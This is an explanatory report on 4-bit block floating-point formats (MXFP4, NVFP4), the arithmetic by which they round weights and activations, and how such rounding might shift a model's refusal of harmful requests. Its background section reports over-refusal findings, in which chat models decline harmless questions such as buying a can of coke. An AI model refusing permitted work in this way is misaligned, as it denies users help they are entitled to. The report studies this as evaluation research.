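# Block floating-point quantisation, refusal behaviour and the reporting of number formats in AI safety evaluations

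## Background: safety tuning, refusal and quantised copies of a model

Quantisation means storing a language model's numbers, or computing with them, in fewer bits than its training used. Developers usually train and test a model in a 16-bit format, but many users run an 8-bit or 4-bit copy because it needs less memory and answers faster. Rounding the numbers changes the model slightly and may change refusal, the model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Developers measure refusal before release and cite it as evidence of safety. Many newer 4-bit copies use block floating-point formats, such as MXFP4 and NVFP4, in which a small block of numbers shares one scale.

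### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the token after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next.

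The simplest rule for picking is greedy decoding, which Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, define as always taking the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so about one run in three would continue with "the". A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how adventurous the draw is. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

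$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and as $T$ approaches zero sampling becomes greedy decoding. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold $p$. Researchers who compare two versions of a model often prefer greedy decoding because it removes the randomness of sampling, although deployed chat models generally sample. Under greedy decoding, a small change in the scores has no visible effect until it changes which token scores highest. The model then continues from different text, and the rest of the reply may be completely different.

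The model computes the scores through a long series of multiplications and additions. *Quantization from the ground up* (Rose, 2026) illustrates one step, in which an input of 2.0 is multiplied by a weight of 0.5 to give 1.0. Training sets the weights, also called parameters, which stay fixed afterwards. The model computes the intermediate results, called activations, afresh for every prompt. A key-value cache stores intermediate results for the tokens already processed, so that the model need not recompute them at each step. The cache grows with the length of the conversation. Quantisation can apply to the weights, the activations and the cache, separately or together.

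### Safety tuning, refusal and over-refusal

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of instructions with suitable responses (instruction tuning) and then towards the replies that human or automated raters prefer (preference optimisation). Safety tuning is the part of this training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) gives "Write a racist tweet" as a request that most models refuse, typically with an apology and a statement that they cannot help. Safety tuning adjusts the same weights that hold the model's grammar and general knowledge, so rounding those weights can also affect refusal.

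Over-refusal is the opposite fault, in which a model declines a harmless request. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call it exaggerated safety in *XSTest*. In their best-known example, a Llama 2 chat model treated a question about buying a can of coke as a request for drugs. With its original system prompt (instructions placed before the user's text), that model fully refused 38% of 250 harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%.

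Training a model to refuse harmful requests can easily make it refuse harmless ones too, which is called over-refusal. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports results for a small Llama 2 model fine-tuned on safety examples that were all harmful requests paired with refusals. The model then declined 54.4% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, a wording meant to get past a model's refusal. The figure was 1.6% when the training mix also contained harmless requests with helpful answers. A quantised copy that refuses more harmful requests than the original is therefore not necessarily safer. It may simply refuse more requests of every kind, which only tests with harmless prompts can reveal.

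### Prompt sets and judges

Studies in this field often use four public sets of test prompts. AdvBench, released by Zou and colleagues in 2023, has 520 short harmful instructions. SORRY-Bench has 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 topics. XSTest pairs 250 safe questions with 200 unsafe counterparts, for example "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". The test portion of WildJailbreak, the dataset from *WildTeaming at Scale*, has 2,000 harmful requests in jailbreak form and 250 harmless ones in the same style.

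These sets differ in how sensitive they are. The review *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reports that Zou and colleagues found safety-tuned models refused the plain AdvBench prompts at rates near 100%. On SORRY-Bench, compliance rates across 56 models ranged from under 10% to more than 50%. A quantised copy could therefore refuse fewer borderline requests than its original and still score almost perfectly on AdvBench. Xie and colleagues found that Llama 2 and Gemma models complied 7 to 30 percentage points more often when the special markers that frame a user's message were missing. Anyone who compares a quantised copy with its original has to keep such details fixed, or the comparison will also measure the effect of different software.

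Evaluations differ in which replies they count as refusals. Xie and colleagues look only at content, so they count a reply that apologises and then gives the harmful instructions as compliance. Röttger and colleagues class such a reply as a partial refusal, and one that only suggests alternatives as a full refusal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a single rate for "refusal/pivot", where a pivot is presumably a turn towards something safer. Refusal rates based on different definitions are therefore not directly comparable.

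Human readers are the usual standard, and they agree well on simple material. XSTest's annotators gave the same label in at least 93.8% of cases for every model. Longer and more ambiguous replies are harder to judge. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. In *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety-testing models that handle text, images and sound, two humans reached a kappa of only 0.56 on whether a reply complied in full and 0.69 on whether it complied at all.

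Reading thousands of replies is slow, so most studies use an automated judge. The oldest kind searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". On SORRY-Bench, this keyword matching agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.37, and Llama Guard 2, a model built to flag unsafe content, at 0.39. GPT-4o with a suitable prompt reached 0.79, and a small Mistral model that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on human labels reached 0.81. Agreement was higher still for a newer judge in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), where Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with one human annotator at 0.86 on harmful compliance and 0.91 on refusal, over 185 replies. But judges are less consistent on some subjects. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same replies to judge.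 The models mostly agreed on violence and crime, but on advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most replies unsafe, unlike the other five.

Judges are also biased, some towards flagging safe replies and others towards missing harmful ones. The judge in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, wrongly flagged 43 safe replies out of 500 and missed only 3 unsafe ones. All 43 opened with a clear refusal and went on to harmless explanation. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), the judge found harm in 21.1% of one model's replies, compared with 38.3% according to human labels. Much of the gap came from replies that a length limit had cut off just as they began to comply. Using the same judge for the original and the quantised copy cancels errors that affect both equally, but it does not help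 if rounding changes what misleads the judge, such as the amount of hedging before an answer.

### What quantisation does and why people use it

The original is the reference version of a model, from which quantised versions are made. It is usually in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format. Rose cites a coding model with 80 billion weights that takes up 159.4 gigabytes, or two bytes per weight. At four bits (half a byte) per weight, the same model would take up about 40 gigabytes, plus a little more for the scales that convert the stored values back to their proper size. The weights would be less precise, because four bits can distinguish only sixteen values.

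A quantised model runs faster because the chip fetches less data from memory for each token, and some chips can also do the arithmetic in 4 bits. NVIDIA's B200 processor handles NVFP4 at about four times the throughput of BF16, according to *ReSET* (2026), a paper on running reasoning models in NVFP4.

Only some quantised models use the faster arithmetic. Weight-only quantisation stores the weights in 4 bits but keeps the activations at 16 (W4A16). This saves memory but, as *PhaseQuant* (2026) notes, gives only a limited gain in speed. W4A4 uses 4 bits for both, so the chip can multiply 4-bit numbers directly. Activations are harder to round because they change with every input and a few of them are far larger than the rest. A scale wide enough for the large ones leaves the others with very few distinct values. *QUADS* (2026) used NVFP4 during reinforcement learning and traced most of the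 resulting instability to the activations rather than the weights. That experiment concerned training, not refusal, but it is a good reason not to assume that a weight-only result holds for W4A4.

The number format of the key-value cache is also chosen separately. *RTP-LLM* (2026), which describes the software Alibaba uses to serve language models, reports that storing the cache in 8 bits halves its size, which matters most for long conversations. In the benchmark tests in *Beam Model Technical Report*, the 8-bit version of the model ran with an 8-bit cache, while the NVFP4 version ran with a 16-bit cache even though its weights were smaller. The label "NVFP4" alone therefore does not specify all the number formats in use.

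Quantisation methods also differ in when they round. Post-training quantisation rounds a finished model without training it further. Some post-training methods round each number to the nearest available value. Others, including the widely used GPTQ and AWQ, run sample text, called calibration data, through the model and use the results to decide how to round. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes quantisation-aware training as simulating the rounding while the model is still learning. At each step the model computes its output with rounded weights, but the training procedure applies its corrections to a full-precision copy, since most corrections are too small to survive rounding. A rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its slope doesn't show how to correct the weights. The usual remedy is to calculate the corrections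 as if no rounding had taken place.

Quantisation-aware training often recovers accuracy that plain rounding loses, but it takes a lot of computation for large models. *Systematic Characterization of LLM Quantization* (2025) describes post-training quantisation as the dominant approach for these models. The choice of method also matters for safety, because it affects the possible causes of a change in refusal. After post-training quantisation, any change must come from the rounding or from the software that runs the model. Quantisation-aware training adds another possible cause, since the extra training examples may themselves strengthen or weaken refusal.

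### Builds and the people who make them

A build is one quantised version of a model, defined by its format, method, calibration data and software. Two 4-bit builds of the same original can differ in any of these. Some builds come from the developer, as Beam's 8-bit and NVFP4 versions did. Hosting companies make others to fit more users onto their machines. OpenRouter passes requests on to many such companies, and its *Provider Routing* documentation lists precisions from 4-bit integers to 32-bit floating point, as well as "unknown". Unless the user asks otherwise, the service spreads requests for one model across the available hosts. A great many builds come from third parties with no link to the developer. Kaya points out that a single command can make one, and that people who check the result usually check only its capabilities.

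This leaves two questions. The first is whether a safety result obtained on the original model holds for the build that people use. If ordinary rounding never changed refusal noticeably, a single test of the original would cover every copy. If it changed refusal in ways that nobody could predict from the format, each build would need its own test. The second question is what a safety report must state for a reader to tell which build its result covers.

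Most of the evidence on the first question concerns integer 4-bit formats, which store each weight as one of sixteen evenly spaced levels, whereas the levels of MXFP4 and NVFP4 are unevenly spaced. *OCGQuant* (2026), which proposes a rounding method for NVFP4, stresses that the format behaves differently from conventional 4-bit integers. It cites earlier work in which a common method for reducing large values, mixing them with their neighbours across a whole layer before rounding, made NVFP4 models less accurate. A refusal result from an integer build is a reason to test an NVFP4 build of the same model, but it cannot replace that test.

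## How block floating-point formats store and round numbers

A model's rounding error depends on which numbers its format can represent and how the software chooses each block's scale. Formats with almost the same number of bits per weight can differ considerably in both.

### Floating point and the shared exponent

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, as in scientific notation but in base two. The exponent gives the rough size of the number and the mantissa gives its digits. For example, 0.9 is $1.8 \times 2^{-1}$. BF16 has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa, so it can represent 1.8 only to the nearest 1/128, and 0.9 becomes 0.8984. The gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size, so the rounding error stays roughly proportional to the number. Fixed-point numbers are evenly spaced. They need simpler circuits, but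 they cover a much narrower range of sizes with the same number of bits.

Block floating point is a compromise between fixed point and floating point. All the numbers in a block share one exponent, normally that of the largest, and each stores only its own sign and fixed-point mantissa. To fit the shared exponent $e_{\max}$, the hardware shifts the mantissa of a number with exponent $e_i$ right by $e_{\max} - e_i$ places and drops the digits that no longer fit.

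Suppose each mantissa has three bits and the largest number in the block is 0.9. In binary, 0.9 begins 0.111001 and 0.1 begins 0.000110. Cutting both off after three binary places turns 0.9 into 0.111, or 0.875, and 0.1 into zero. If the hardware instead rounds to the nearest value that three bits can store, 0.1 becomes 0.001 in binary, or 0.125.

The numerical analyst James Wilkinson studied block floating-point algorithms in the 1960s, and engineers used the method in signal processing to approximate floating-point arithmetic on fixed-point chips. *Pushing the Limits of Narrow Precision Inferencing at Cloud Scale* (Rouhani, Lo and colleagues, 2020) describes Microsoft Floating Point (MSFP), the format with which Microsoft brought the method to large-scale AI services. In MSFP12, sixteen numbers share an 8-bit exponent and each has a sign bit and three mantissa bits, for an average of 4.5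 bits per number.

Block floating point saves hardware in the dot product, the sum of products that makes up most of a model's arithmetic. To compute the dot product of two blocks, the chip adds their shared exponents once, then multiplies and adds the mantissas as small integers. A very large number reduces the precision of the other numbers in its block, but not of those in other blocks. Rouhani and colleagues measured thousands of arrays of numbers from neural networks and found that one extra mantissa bit lowered the ratio of rounding noise to signal by almost 3.2 decibels, while doubling the block size raised it by only about 0.5 decibels.

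Later formats let the scale vary somewhat within a block. *Shared Microexponents* (Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives each pair of numbers its own one-bit exponent below the shared one. The *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023), an industry standard, goes further and gives every element its own small exponent. AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm developed it together for the Open Compute Project, an industry body for open hardware designs. The specification covers 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit formats, and the 4-bit format is called MXFP4.

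### MXFP4 and NVFP4

The two formats use the same 4-bit elements. Each has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, a layout that engineers write as E2M1. If the exponent field holds $E$ and the mantissa bit is $M$, the magnitude is

$$2^{E-1}\left(1 + \tfrac{M}{2}\right) \text{ for } E > 0, \qquad \tfrac{M}{2} \text{ for } E = 0.$$

The representable magnitudes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with either sign. They are 0.5 apart up to 2, 1 apart from 2 to 4, and 2 apart from 4 to 6. A scaled value of 5 is therefore 1 away from the nearest representable value, the largest distance possible within the format's range.

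MXFP4 has blocks of 32 elements and an 8-bit shared scale that can only be a power of two (E8M0, meaning eight exponent bits and no mantissa). In the specification's standard procedure, Rouhani and colleagues take the largest power of two that does not exceed the block's largest magnitude $m$, and divide it by 4, the largest power of two among the elements:

$$X = 2^{\lfloor \log_2 m \rfloor - 2}$$

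The software divides every number in the block by $X$ and rounds the result to the nearest element. Any result above 6 becomes 6, an error called saturation. The model later recovers each number by multiplying its element by $X$.

The specification recommends that implementations support this procedure but does not require it, and it allows other ways of choosing the scale and rounding. It also does not specify the order or internal precision of the additions in a dot product. Two compliant implementations can therefore store the same original values differently, or compute slightly different outputs from identical stored weights.

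NVFP4 has blocks of 16 and a more precise scale. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a technical report from NVIDIA, describes how it works. The scale is itself an 8-bit floating-point number with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits (E4M3), so it can fall between powers of two. Its largest possible value is 448, and its range is narrow, so a further 32-bit scale applies to the whole tensor (an array of numbers, such as one layer's weight matrix). In the notation of Cook, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Four Over Six*, the tensor scale $\alpha$ and the scale $\Delta_b$ of block $b$ are

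$$\alpha = \frac{\max |x|}{6 \times 448}, \qquad \Delta_b = \mathrm{round}_{\mathrm{E4M3}}\!\left(\frac{m_b}{6\alpha}\right)$$

where $m_b$ is the largest magnitude in the block. The software divides each number by $\alpha\Delta_b$ and rounds it to the nearest element. The aim is to map the largest number in every block to 6, the top of the element range.

Storage per weight depends on the block size. An MXFP4 block takes $32 \times 4 + 8 = 136$ bits, or 4.25 bits per weight. An NVFP4 block takes $16 \times 4 + 8 = 72$ bits, or 4.5 bits per weight, and the single tensor scale adds almost nothing. Rose's coding model of 80 billion weights would take about 42 gigabytes in MXFP4 and 45 in NVFP4 if every weight were in the 4-bit format.

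### One block in five versions

Suppose a block contains 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.03, and zeros elsewhere. Under the standard MXFP4 rule, the largest power of two below 0.9 is 0.5, so the scale is 0.5/4 = 0.125. Dividing 0.9 by 0.125 gives 7.2, which saturates to 6, and multiplying by the scale again gives 6 × 0.125 = 0.75. The smallest nonzero number, 0.03, becomes 0.24 after division and rounds to zero.

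For NVFP4, ignoring the tensor scale, the ideal scale is 0.9/6 = 0.15, and the nearest value the scale format can represent is 0.15625. Dividing 0.9 by this scale gives 5.76, which rounds to 6 and is decoded as 0.9375. The smallest number becomes 0.192 and still rounds to zero. The table also includes the three-bit shared exponent, with truncation and with rounding, and a 4-bit integer format whose scale is 0.9/7.

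| Original | MXFP4 | NVFP4 | Shared exponent, truncated | Shared exponent, rounded | 4-bit integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.938 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.643 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.313 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.257 |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.078 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.129 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This block is a bad case for MXFP4, whose total squared error here is about ten times that of NVFP4. If the largest number had been 0.75 instead of 0.9, both formats would have used a scale of exactly 0.125 and stored identical elements. A power-of-two scale can place the largest number anywhere from 4 up to 8. A number that lands just below 8 saturates at 6, losing about a quarter of its size, and one that lands near 5 is off by about 20% whichever way it rounds. The NVFP4 scale puts the largest number close to 6, so that number's only error comes from rounding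 the scale. This error is at most about 6% unless the scale is close to the bottom of its range.

Numbers smaller than a quarter of the scale round to zero, because the smallest non-zero element is 0.5. In NVFP4 this cut-off is about 1/24 of the block's largest number. In MXFP4 it varies between 1/32 and 1/16, depending on where the largest number falls. In the example, a value of 0.035 would round to 0.0625 in MXFP4 but to zero in NVFP4, because the low MXFP4 scale that made 0.9 saturate also lowers the cut-off.

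Outliers do more damage than either effect. Adding a value of 9 to the same block raises the NVFP4 scale to 1.5, so 0.9 and 0.6 both become 0.75 and every other value except the 9 becomes zero. An outlier affects 15 neighbours in NVFP4 and 31 in MXFP4, which is the main argument for small blocks.

*Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026), a paper from Meta, measured the two differences separately in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Its measure is the signal-to-noise ratio

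$$\mathrm{QSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\lVert A \rVert^2}{\lVert A - \hat{A} \rVert^2}$$

where $A$ is the original tensor and $\hat{A}$ the rounded one. Halving the block size from 32 to 16 cut the share of activations that became zero from 20% to 13% and improved the ratio by about 1 decibel, or about a fifth less squared error. Giving the scale three mantissa bits improved it by 3 to 4 decibels, which removes half or more of the squared error. The more precise scale needs a larger circuit, however. In Meta's model of chip area, it made the matrix-multiplication unit 12.6% larger, whereas smaller blocks added only 2%.

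Like NVFP4, the HiFloat4 format uses an average of 4.5 bits per number. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes blocks of 64 numbers, each with 32 bits of scaling information. One 8-bit scale covers the whole block, and one-bit exponents can double the scale for each group of eight numbers and again for each group of four. The elements themselves range from 0 to 1.75 in steps of 0.25. On random matrices with a normal distribution, the squared errors of HiFloat4, NVFP4 and MXFP4 were in the ratio 1 : 1.32 : 1.89. Real weights and activations have more outliers than a normal distribution, so the ratio could differ in an actual model.

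### How integer groups differ

Integer 4-bit formats also use a scale for each block, but their levels are evenly spaced. In Rouhani and colleagues' *Shared Microexponents*, the scale is the largest magnitude divided by 7, and each number rounds to a whole multiple of it. The maximum rounding error is therefore half the scale for both large and small numbers. In 4-bit floating-point formats, the maximum error is smallest near zero and largest near the top of the block's range. Cook and colleagues point out that the largest floating-point element is 12 times the smallest non-zero one, compared with 7 times for integers, so small numbers that share a block with larger ones are less often rounded to zero.

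Many integer formats also store an offset, which lets the sixteen levels cover a range not centred on zero. If all the weights in a group lie between 0.2 and 0.9, an integer format with an offset can space its levels about 0.047 apart across just that range. MXFP4 and NVFP4 have no offset, so half of their levels would be negative and useless for such a group.

The choice of scale can matter more than the choice of element. *Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* (2025) compared floating-point and integer elements in blocks of 32. Floating point did better when both had the same kind of scale and the numbers had no other treatment. But integers with a 16-bit scale beat plainly rounded MXFP4, which has a power-of-two scale, on all six models in the paper's main comparison. The integer format used 4.5 bits per number, slightly more than MXFP4. "Integer" and "floating point"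 are therefore poor guides to the size of the error unless the block size and the scale are also known.

### Choosing a better scale

The easiest way to reduce the error is to change how the software picks the scale, since the stored format stays the same. NVIDIA typically rounds the MXFP4 scale up, because saturation has caused problems in training. In the worked block, this gives a scale of 0.25 instead of 0.125. The largest number then comes back as 1.0, an error of 11% instead of 17%, but the cut-off below which numbers become zero rises from 0.03125 to 0.0625. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* illustrates the drawback of rounding up with a block whose largest number is slightly above 3. The block's scale rounds up to 1, so the largest number rounds to 3 and the element values 4 and 6 go unused.

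Overflow-aware scaling, which the Meta paper introduces, chooses between the two rules for each block so that the largest scaled number falls between 3.5 and 7. A value of 6.6 saturates to 6. Doubling the scale would turn 6.6 into 3.3, which rounds to 3 with the same relative error, so the method keeps the smaller scale because it preserves more small numbers. A value of 7.6 would lose 21% to saturation, so the method doubles the scale, and the resulting 3.8 rounds to 4 with an error of 5.3%. About 15% of blocks benefited.

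The same paper proposes macro block scaling, which multiplies each run of 128 numbers by a finer factor between 1 and 2 before rounding. Together the two methods narrowed the accuracy gap between MXFP4 and NVFP4 from about 10% to under 1%. However, these results come from blocks of 16 on hardware built for NVFP4, not the standard's blocks of 32, so they apply to a modified MXFP4 and not to every build labelled MXFP4.

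NVFP4, by contrast, loses accuracy mainly from rounding its elements. Cook and colleagues simulated Llama 3.1 8B in NVFP4 and kept either the scales or the elements at high precision. The model's predictions recovered completely with high-precision elements but barely improved with high-precision scales. When they rounded only numbers above a certain size, most of the damage came from scaled values around 5, which fall in the wide gap between the representable values 4 and 6.

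Four Over Six quantises each block twice, mapping its largest number once to 6 and once to 4, and keeps the version with the smaller squared error. For the block 10, 20, 30, 40, the usual method of mapping the largest number to 6 gives a scale of 6.5 and returns 9.75, 19.5, 26 and 39. Mapping 40 to 4 gives a scale of 10 and returns all four numbers exactly. For the block 15, 30, 120, 180, mapping to 6 is exact and mapping to 4 is worse, so the choice has to be made for each block. Smaller rounding errors did not always make a better model. Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Choosing the scale for each block raised it slightly for Qwen3 1.7B, from 23.06 to 23.60.

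### Calibrated rounding

Rounding each weight to its nearest level minimises the error in the weights, but not necessarily the error in the layer's output, which is what affects the rest of the model. GPTQ uses calibration data to reduce the output error. It rounds the weights one column at a time and adjusts the unrounded weights to compensate for the errors so far.

In a small example, two weights are both 0.4, and the only available levels are 0 and 1. Rounding to the nearest level makes both 0. If the calibration text always gives both weights the same input $x$, the original outputs $0.8x$ and the rounded copy outputs 0. GPTQ instead rounds the first weight to 0, adds the missing 0.4 to the second and rounds the resulting 0.8 to 1. The output is then $x$, which reduces the error from $0.8x$ to $0.2x$.

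If the two weights receive inputs $x$ and $-x$ from another text, the original and plainly rounded weights both produce zero, but the calibrated weights produce $-x$. Calibrated rounding reduces the error on inputs that resemble the calibration text and may increase it on others. Two builds with the same format and method can therefore behave differently if their makers used different calibration data.

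GPTQ improved MXFP4 results fairly consistently in the *Block Rotation* comparison. For LLaMA 3.2 1B, average accuracy on five sets of test questions rose from 46.9% with plain rounding to 48.5% with GPTQ, compared with 53.8% for the original model. Perplexity also improved, but the accuracy figures are better evidence because the calibration data and the perplexity test both came from WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

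### Rotation and why it can fail

Rotation methods spread outliers over many numbers before rounding. They usually multiply the numbers by a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same magnitude but differ in sign. Applied to the four values 8, 0, 0, 0, such a matrix gives 4, 4, 4, 4. The outlier is gone, although the sum of the squares is still 64. Because the matrix $H$ is orthogonal, rotating the weights to match cancels the effect on the output:

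$$(AH)(H^{\top}B) = AB$$

Without rounding, the result would be exactly the same as before. With rounding, the chip works with numbers that are closer together in size.

Rotation works well for integer formats that use one scale for a whole row of numbers, where a single outlier would otherwise make the entire row much less precise. In MXFP4, each block of 32 numbers has its own scale, so an outlier affects only its own block. Rotating across the whole layer spreads that outlier over thousands of numbers. In a sample of activations from LLaMA 3 8B, rotation removed nearly all values above 3, about 1% of the total, but raised the share above 1.5 from about 5% to 11%. More than 70% of the blocks that had contained no outlier then needed a substantially larger scale. The total error rose because MXFP4 is least accurate for the large numbers in a block, and blocks without outliers are by far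 the most common. For LLaMA 2 7B, rotation with plain rounding raised perplexity from 7.08 to 13.09.

*Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* proposes rotating each block of 32 numbers separately, so that an outlier spreads only to numbers that already shared its scale. Combining this with GPTQ gave lower perplexity than GPTQ alone on every model tested. Of the rotation sizes tested, the one that matched the block size gave the best results.

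Castro, Egiazarian and colleagues (2025) found in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* that rotation, even within blocks, helps MXFP4 but hurts NVFP4 when the software then rounds each number to the nearest level. This is partly because NVFP4 normally stores the largest number in each block almost as precisely as an 8-bit format would, but after rotation that number is mixed with the rest of the block and takes on the average error.

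The rest of their explanation concerns the small numbers that become zero. They model unrotated weights with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, and rotated weights with a normal distribution. Let $G$ be the block size and $\delta$ the cut-off below which numbers vanish, as a fraction of the block's largest number. For these elements $\delta$ is 1/24. As blocks grow, the share of the total squared size that survives rounding falls in proportion to

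$$(\log G)^2\, G^{-\delta} \text{ for Laplace}, \qquad \sqrt{\log G}\; G^{-\delta^2} \text{ for normal}.$$

Since $\delta^2$ is much smaller than $\delta$, the normal distribution loses less in very large blocks, so rotation helps. In small blocks the Laplace distribution loses less, so rotation hurts. The formulas hold only for large $G$, so they can't be used to find the block size at which rotation starts to help. However, measurements on Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, and rotation hurt at a block size of 16.

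Castro and colleagues' method, MR-GPTQ, combines rotation within blocks, a search for better scales and calibrated rounding. It brought MXFP4 to within 1–2% of NVFP4's accuracy. Developers can therefore recover much of the accuracy that a coarse format loses, so the format's name alone is a weak guide to how far a quantised model differs from the original.

### Why 4-bit activations add a different kind of error

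In a weight-only build, the rounding happens once. If $W$ is a weight matrix and $E$ its rounding error, the layer computes $(W+E)x$ for every input $x$. The build is in effect a slightly different model with fixed weights. A W4A4 build also rounds the activations, which adds an error $\delta(x)$ that changes with each input:

$$(W + E)(x + \delta(x)) - Wx = Ex + W\delta(x) + E\delta(x)$$

No fixed change to the weights could reproduce the last two terms, which also depend on neighbouring activations through the shared scale. In the worked NVFP4 block, an activation of 0.1 becomes 0.078 when the largest value in the block is 0.9, but becomes zero if one of its neighbours is 9. Changing a word in the prompt can therefore change how the model rounds an activation even if the activation's own value stays the same.

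Activation scales are also harder to choose. Rouhani and colleagues explain in *Shared Microexponents* that the maker of a build can compute weight scales in advance, but activations depend on data the model has not yet seen. Software must either set cautious scales beforehand or compute new ones as it runs. If it computes NVFP4's tensor scale over a batch of requests from several users, a large activation in one request could slightly alter the rounding in another.

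The extra error can be large. In *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning*, Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues (2023) converted LLaMA 7B directly, with no calibration. Perplexity rose from 9.5 for the 32-bit original to 11.1 with MXFP4 weights and 6-bit activations, and to 27.2 with MXFP4 for both. These figures come from an old model and the simplest kind of rounding, and newer methods do much better.

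### Which layers are most sensitive

Rounding affects some parts of a model more than others. A typical language model is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention part gathers information from other tokens. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately, using an "up" and a "gate" matrix to expand its list of activations and a "down" matrix to shrink it again.

*Diagnosing FP4 Inference* (Cim, Kandemir and Topcu, 2026) applied 4-bit rounding to one type of matrix at a time in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. In both MXFP4 and NVFP4, the up and down matrices were the most sensitive and the attention matrices the least. Outliers in the inputs explain only part of this difference. The largest input to the down matrix was on average 80 to 334 times the 99.9th percentile of activations, but the ratio was only 5.5 to 10 for the up matrix, which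 was about as sensitive.

The position of the sensitive layers varied more. Cim and colleagues also kept one layer's matrix at 16 bits while the others were in 4 bits. Later layers often mattered most, but in the smallest model under MXFP4 some early layers mattered a great deal. In the 14-billion-parameter model under MXFP4, keeping certain early layers at 16 bits made perplexity slightly worse, so errors in different layers can partly cancel out. All of these results are perplexities on Wikipedia text from simulated 4-bit arithmetic, so they do not show which layers matter most for refusal.

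NVIDIA's training experiments give stronger evidence that the last layers need higher precision. Training failed when every linear layer (one that multiplies its input by a weight matrix) was in NVFP4, but succeeded when the last few layers stayed in BF16. The report recommends keeping about 15% of the network at higher precision, most of it near the end. Part of the problem was error in the corrections made to the weights, which happen only during training. Even so, as Cook and colleagues note, developers who quantise a model after training also normally keep some parts at high precision, namely the token embeddings (the model's numerical representations of its vocabulary), the final output layer and the attention calculations. Most "4-bit" models are therefore mixtures of precisions, and two NVFP4 builds of the same original may differ in which parts are in 4 bits.

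## Theory: how a rounding error could change a refusal

Rounding affects refusal only if it changes the tokens a model produces. There are four arguments for how this could happen, based on the gap between the scores of competing tokens, the importance of a reply's opening words, how a model represents refusal internally, and the small size of the weight changes from safety tuning. These arguments lead to different predictions about whether a 4-bit copy will refuse more or less often than its original.

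### Decision margins

Suppose a model is about to answer a harmful request and gives "Sorry" a score of 12.0 and "Sure" a score of 11.6. The gap of 0.4 is the decision margin $m$, counted here as positive when the refusing token leads. Under greedy decoding the model opens with "Sorry", exactly as it would if the margin were 5. If $E_i$ is the rounding error in weight $w_i$, the margin after rounding is, to first order,

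$$m' \approx m + \sum_i \frac{\partial m}{\partial w_i} E_i$$

Each term is the error in one weight times the margin's sensitivity to that weight. The choice flips when the sum is opposite in sign to $m$ and larger in magnitude.

In a toy model with three weights, suppose the sensitivities are 2, −1 and 4 and the rounding errors are −0.05, 0.1 and −0.06. The products of each sensitivity and its error add up to −0.1 − 0.1 − 0.24 = −0.44, so the margin falls from 0.4 to −0.04 and the model opens with "Sure". A prompt with the same sensitivities and a margin of 5 would still get a refusal. If all three errors had the opposite sign, the margin of 0.4 would rise to 0.84.

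A real model has billions of such terms, and most of them cancel. A million terms of size 0.001 with random signs typically add up to about 1 in either direction. If 50.1% of them were negative instead of 50%, the total would fall by another 2. Two rounding methods with equally large errors can therefore have quite different effects on refusal. In a W4A4 build, rounding the activations adds more terms, which vary from prompt to prompt.

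Random noise is not always a good substitute for rounding error, even when it is the same size. Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) observed in *Accuracy is not all you need* that adding random noise to a model's weights makes its answers flip much as compression does. But in *Bits or permutations?* (2026), 4-bit rounding left a 0.6-billion-parameter model 3.4 percentage points less accurate than one draw of noise of the same size did, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model 11.9 points more accurate. Accuracy also varied between draws. Two of them gave the smaller model accuracies of 38.6% and 33.4%, and rounding fell between the two.

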